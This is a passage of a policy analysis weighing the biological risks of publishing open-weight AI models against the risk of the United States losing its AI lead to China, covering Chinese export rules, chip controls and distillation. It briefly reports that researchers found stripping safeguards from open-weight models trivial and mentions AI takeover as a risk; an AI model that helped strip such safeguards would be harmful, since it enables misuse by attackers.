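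Chinese developers had begun to restrict some releases by August. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model, DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

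These changes came after American companies had restricted their own best hacking models, but that doesn't prove that the Chinese companies were following them. They had also seen their own government propose new rules. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls that would require a licence to send the weights of certain models abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

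- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

The draft would not immediately end access to open Chinese models, because it exempts weights that are already public. That exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI could face simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. If officials approved every open release automatically, the rule would change little for a would-be attacker. Public consultation ran until 15 November, so the final version may differ.

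*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the draft would also leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. The two arguments depend on different kinds of Chinese competition. A customer who loses access to an American model can switch to a closed Chinese one, so R Street's argument about redirection would still hold. A terrorist who wants a model without refusals or monitoring needs the weights. If future Chinese models were closed, withholding American weights would do more to reduce biological risk, though the older open models would remain available.

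So far, most of China's stated concern has been about hacking. The Commerce Ministry justified the draft by citing attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and Z.AI's delay was also about hacking. But Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon have enough biological ability to do harm.

### A shared interest in preventing an attack

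A contagious virus released in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days, so the Chinese government has good reason to fear a terrorist with an American model, just as Washington has reason to fear one with a Chinese model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026, after unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It calls for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology, which it describes as a problem no country can manage alone. The statement doesn't bind either government.

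Official talks began with a similar concern. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol seems unlikely to work while companies in either country publish models that anyone can download.

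In September the US and Chinese governments formally established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes their official statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither government singles out biological weapons in the quoted passages.

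In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). For biological risk, this could be more useful than the incident channel. If Chinese and American developers used similar tests, each government could better judge whether the other's open models were dangerous, and neither country's companies would bear the burden of testing alone. But sharing tests would not require either country to withhold a model that failed them.

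Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement concerns military decisions, so it would not stop a terrorist from using a published model.

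The wider rivalry continues. Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips just before the summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

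## How can the two risks be compared in one calculation?

Suppose an American company has trained a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and no open model can yet do the same. If the company publishes the weights, a pandemic becomes more likely until someone else would have published an equivalent model. If it withholds them, the United States may become more likely to lose its AI lead. Expected deaths are a crude unit for measuring both risks.

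The estimated number of lives saved by withholding a model equals the years of exposure avoided, times the rise in the annual chance of a pandemic, times the number of people the pandemic would kill. Only the years before an equivalent open model appears count, because an attacker could use that model afterward.

To estimate how many lives withholding would cost, start with the rise in the chance of losing the lead. Countries often lose a technological lead and suffer nothing worse than lost sales, so multiply by the chance that the loss becomes a catastrophe, and then by the deaths in that catastrophe. Counting only these deaths, the company should withhold the weights when

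t × ΔpB × LB > ΔpG × c × LG

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **t** | Years of exposure avoided before an equivalent open model appears |
| **ΔpB** | Rise in the annual chance of a pandemic if the company publishes |
| **LB** | Deaths in the pandemic |
| **ΔpG** | Rise in the chance of losing the AI lead if the company withholds |
| **c** | Chance that a lost lead becomes a catastrophe |
| **LG** | Size of that catastrophe, in deaths |

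### A worked example

Greenblatt's estimates imply about 30,000 expected deaths a year from pandemics like COVID-19, or about 100,000 including worse pandemics. If an equivalent Chinese model would appear in six months, withholding the American one would prevent half of those deaths, or 15,000 to 50,000.

Nobody has published estimates for the geopolitical half of the formula, so the numbers used for it here are illustrative. If a lost lead has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 300 million people, about four times as many as the Second World War, the expected death toll from losing the lead is 15 million. Withholding the model then breaks even if it raises the chance of losing the lead by 0.1 percentage points (15,000 ÷ 15 million), or by 0.33 points on the higher pandemic estimate. If a lost lead has only a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe, the break-even figures are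 ten times higher.

| Time until an equivalent open model | Lives saved by withholding | Break-even rise in the chance of losing the lead, if c = 5% | The same, if c = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3 months** | 7,500 to 25,000 | 0.05 to 0.17 points | 0.5 to 1.7 points |
| **6 months** | 15,000 to 50,000 | 0.1 to 0.33 points | 1 to 3.3 points |
| **1 year** | 30,000 to 100,000 | 0.2 to 0.67 points | 2 to 6.7 points |

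The biological estimate matters as much as the geopolitical ones. Righetti's assumptions give about 12,000 extra deaths a year. A six-month delay would then save about 6,000 lives, and the break-even figures would fall to 0.04 and 0.4 points.

A break-even figure narrows the dispute about catastrophes to whether withholding this one model for six months would raise the chance that America loses its lead by more than 0.1 percentage points. Such small probabilities are hard to judge, but adding them up across models can help. If withholding each model raised the chance by 0.33 points, withholding 30 would raise it by about ten points. Someone who finds that total too high should also lower the estimate for each model.

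### What if the numbers change?

The comparison depends on more than the size of each catastrophe, because each side of the formula is a product and is zero if any of its factors is zero. If an equally dangerous Chinese model is already available, t is zero, and withholding the American one saves nobody, even if a pandemic would kill a billion people. If withholding the model would not affect America's chance of keeping its lead, ΔpG is zero, and withholding it causes no deaths from a lost lead, even if losing the lead would kill everyone alive.

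The larger the possible loss, the smaller the change in probability worth worrying about. If LG were 8 billion instead of 300 million, the break-even figures would be about 27 times lower. But somebody would still have to show that withholding the model made losing the lead more likely.

ΔpG can also be negative. If an open American model would help Chinese developers more than the loss of foreign users would hurt America, withholding the weights protects the lead. Suppose withholding them lowers the chance of losing the lead by 0.1 percentage points. With c at 5%, that saves another 15,000 lives, so a six-month delay saves 30,000 to 65,000 in all. Withholding then reduces both the risk of a pandemic and the risk of losing the lead to China, and it is worthwhile even when t is zero.

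Greenblatt thinks a release is bad if it reveals major new training methods that the most relevant competitors don't know (*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*). But he thinks most AI companies leak so much that this rarely determines whether a release is bad.

ΔpG and c must refer to the same kind of lead. Combining a high ΔpG from the adoption argument with a high c from the military argument gives an alarmingly high result that applies to neither kind of lead.

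### What the formula leaves out

The geopolitical inputs are guesses, and errors in them multiply. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Anyone can choose inputs that give the answer they want, so an advocate who uses the formula should publish the inputs as well as the answer.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the inputs are not independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve gradually or in a sudden jump. On average, withholding a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead, and a lost lead has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. Multiplying these averages gives 15,000 expected deaths. But if withholding affects the lead only when AI improves gradually, and a lost lead can lead to catastrophe only after a jump, the true figure is zero. If both effects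 occur only after a jump, it is 30,000.

Each catastrophe can also cause the other. A pandemic could let whichever country recovered first take the AI lead, and a war over AI could provoke a biological attack.

Counting only deaths especially understates the lost-lead argument. A permanent world dictatorship might kill relatively few people and still ruin billions of lives. Someone who thinks a lifetime under it is half as bad as death could count its effect on 8 billion people as 4 billion deaths, which would divide the break-even figures by about 13. The formula also omits recessions, nonfatal illness, and the benefits that hospitals and researchers would get from an open model.

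Most of the people at risk live outside the United States and China. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic killed people evenly everywhere, a government that counted only American deaths would count about 600 of 15,000 expected deaths. It would then accept far more biological risk on behalf of people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no vote in the decision. Counting everyone affects both sides of the formula, because many of these people would also lose something if American companies withheld their models, and they could suffer under Chinese dominance.

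The calculation needs separate terms for war and for loss of control of AI. Greenblatt tentatively favours release because his calculation includes the danger of an AI takeover. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns that a preoccupation with open models as a source of national power could encourage a reckless arms race. If so, publishing quickly to protect the lead could increase the danger of war as well as of a pandemic.

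### Comparing whole policies

A government usually has options between publishing every model and banning open weights. Just Security recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. Vetted researchers might get every component of a model that could help design biological weapons, while anyone could download less risky models. Independent overseers would check companies' judgments.

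In an invented example, American companies want to publish ten models, one of which is dangerous. Withholding the dangerous one would save 15,000 to 50,000 lives. Withholding any model would raise the chance of losing the lead by 0.05 percentage points, which would lead to 7,500 deaths at the earlier values of c and LG.

| Policy | Lives saved from pandemics | Lives lost through a weaker lead | Net effect compared with publishing everything |
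|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish all ten** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Withhold all ten** | 15,000 to 50,000 | 75,000 | 25,000 to 60,000 lives lost |
| **Test all ten and withhold the dangerous one** | 15,000 to 50,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 to 42,500 lives saved |

In this example, testing does best, publishing everything comes second, and a ban does worst. If the test missed the dangerous model half the time, its benefit would halve, but testing would still do best. The example ignores the time tests take, and the result could change if testing delayed every model by months.

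Many biological defences hardly involve AI models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several capable open-weight models, but she describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. Her team's strategy is to control access to dangerous information, keep attackers from obtaining DNA and RNA, detect misuse early, respond better to an attack, and get better at tracing whoever was responsible. Of these measures, only controlling information clearly requires AI companies to restrict their models.

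The table sorts policies by their probable effect on both risks.

| Policy | Chance of an AI-enabled pandemic | Chance that America loses the lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | Probably lower, because capable Chinese open models arrive later | Lower at first, disputed in the long run |
| **Action against large-scale distillation** | Probably a little lower | Lower |
| **DNA screening and outbreak response** | Lower | Almost unchanged |
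| **Testing the most capable models** | Lower, if companies act on the results | Almost unchanged, if the tests are quick |
| **Withholding one dangerous model** | Lower until an equivalent appears | Unclear |
| **Withholding all open weights** | Lower until equivalents appear | Higher for adoption, unclear for capability |
| **Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models** | Almost unchanged | Unclear |
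| **Publishing everything untested** | Higher | Unclear |

### Chip export controls

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to prevent authoritarian states from building stronger AI than America. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake America without American ones. He thinks the controls also indirectly help prevent misuse, because they slow the development of models outside American jurisdiction.

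In the formula, slower Chinese progress makes America less likely to lose its lead and delays any equivalent open model. It therefore gives an American company more time to test a model and makes withholding a dangerous one more worthwhile.

American policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official responsible, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the adoption argument applied to chips. People who care mainly about the most capable models usually want to withhold the chips, so the fear of losing to China can justify either policy.

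Chinese companies had also found a way around the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop companies from getting around its controls this way. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to rent Chinese customers more than the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with some exceptions for American companies.

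Early signs suggest the rule may slow Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, is a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November 2026, until 2027.

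If that added six months to the wait for an equivalent open model, t would rise from half a year to a year. Withholding a dangerous American model would then save 30,000 to 100,000 lives instead of 15,000 to 50,000. A strict Chinese limit on open releases could lengthen the wait by years.

The delay could also be shorter than the sources expect. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November and claims that the 750-billion-parameter model performs like models about three or four times as large. Chinese companies also get around the export controls. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China.

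### Do the controls help China's own chipmakers?

Critics of Amodei's position argue that chip controls mainly fuel the growth of China's own chip industry, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026, its share had fallen to 34%, according to a figure from the research company IDC cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000.

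Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he has an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese company that cannot rely on American chips will help pay for Chinese research and adapt its software to Chinese chips. It may then keep using them even if Washington lifts the controls. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Zhang Yi, the founder of a Chinese research firm, who expects the latest restrictions to act as "an accelerator" for domestic chips.

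The usual reply is that China would build its own chip industry anyway. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Beijing encouraged companies to buy domestic chips instead. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier controls may be part of the reason Beijing wanted independence.

A better reply is that a larger market share does not mean enough computing power. Huawei's share can grow while Chinese developers as a whole have fewer good chips than they want. According to The Business Times, Moonshot does not think computing capacity in China could replace what it rents abroad. Chip counts also don't measure quality, and Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* reports that Chinese AI systems remain worse than the best Western, South Korean and Taiwanese ones. The article nevertheless concludes that the controls did little to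 slow China's technological development.

Both sides may be right about different periods. If the decisive years for AI come soon, slowing China now could matter more than a stronger Huawei in 2035. If the country that uses AI best over several decades gains most, the controls' long-term help to Chinese chipmakers could outweigh the early delay. The controls also have less effect on adoption. A Chinese founder quoted in The Straits Times says the controls have hardly affected companies that build AI into their products, since few of them train models.

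Chip controls could also make cooperation harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that if the AI companies' warnings are correct, the two presidents should begin working together now to reduce the risks from AI and biological weapons. That would probably be easier if the United States and China were not also fighting over chips, though they have still held talks during that dispute.

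### Action against large-scale distillation

A company that lacks chips can save computing power by distilling someone else's model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models.

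The distillation that American officials object to is much larger in scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but they say these campaigns are the core of the companies' strategy and that the companies used reseller networks to get around restrictions on Chinese customers.

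Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before K3's release, so its outputs could probably have influenced only the last stage of training. Moonshot has attributed K3's improvement to changes in its design.

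It is unclear how much distillation narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic claims that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead. Researchers in Shanghai similarly warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

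Companies can act against distillation without a new law. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Sources told Reuters that these measures had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. But a company could mistake an honest customer for a distiller and worsen their answers without their knowing.

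The government could go further by passing the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and putting the Chinese companies responsible on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Hansen (2026) supports both measures in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that they would give America more time to develop AI safely. Her argument works only if American companies use that time for safety.

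Less distillation would probably delay Chinese open models, but it might do little to delay their dangerous biological abilities. The agencies list skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot that include programming, mathematics and writing, but not biology. The effect on pandemics is therefore less certain than the effect on the lead. Publishing the weights of American models would also undermine the policy, because anyone can download and distil such models without the developer noticing. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

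### Which measures do both camps accept?

Both camps already accept some testing of the most capable models. Amodei calls mandatory testing of open and closed models "close to a consensus", and says the Trump administration and parts of the industry have moved towards it. The companies that signed the July letter opposed a ban but admitted, according to CBS News, that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks".

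They agree less about how testing should work. Zuckerberg objected to government reviews of 30 or 60 days, so a short test by an independent laboratory might attract more support than a long one by an official agency. The companies would also have to agree on what happens to a model that fails.

Both sides also support controls on dangerous biological materials. Greenblatt wants better DNA screening, and Zuckerberg wants tighter control of physical materials. Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories want to ban open weights as a category, and both favour targeted measures against distillation, though Meta wants legal protection for some distillation. Chip controls are much more divisive because Nvidia would lose sales and some people expect China's chipmakers to benefit.

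The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade with something for each camp. AI companies would be exempt from competition law so they could cooperate on safety and against distillation. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models, each after passing an independent risk assessment.

Such a model would have to attract users from Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not give away the company's secrets. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. The best candidates are probably models that match what Chinese companies have already published, since releasing them adds little danger and could still win users for America. A company would need to check that its model matches the Chinese ones in biology as well as programming.
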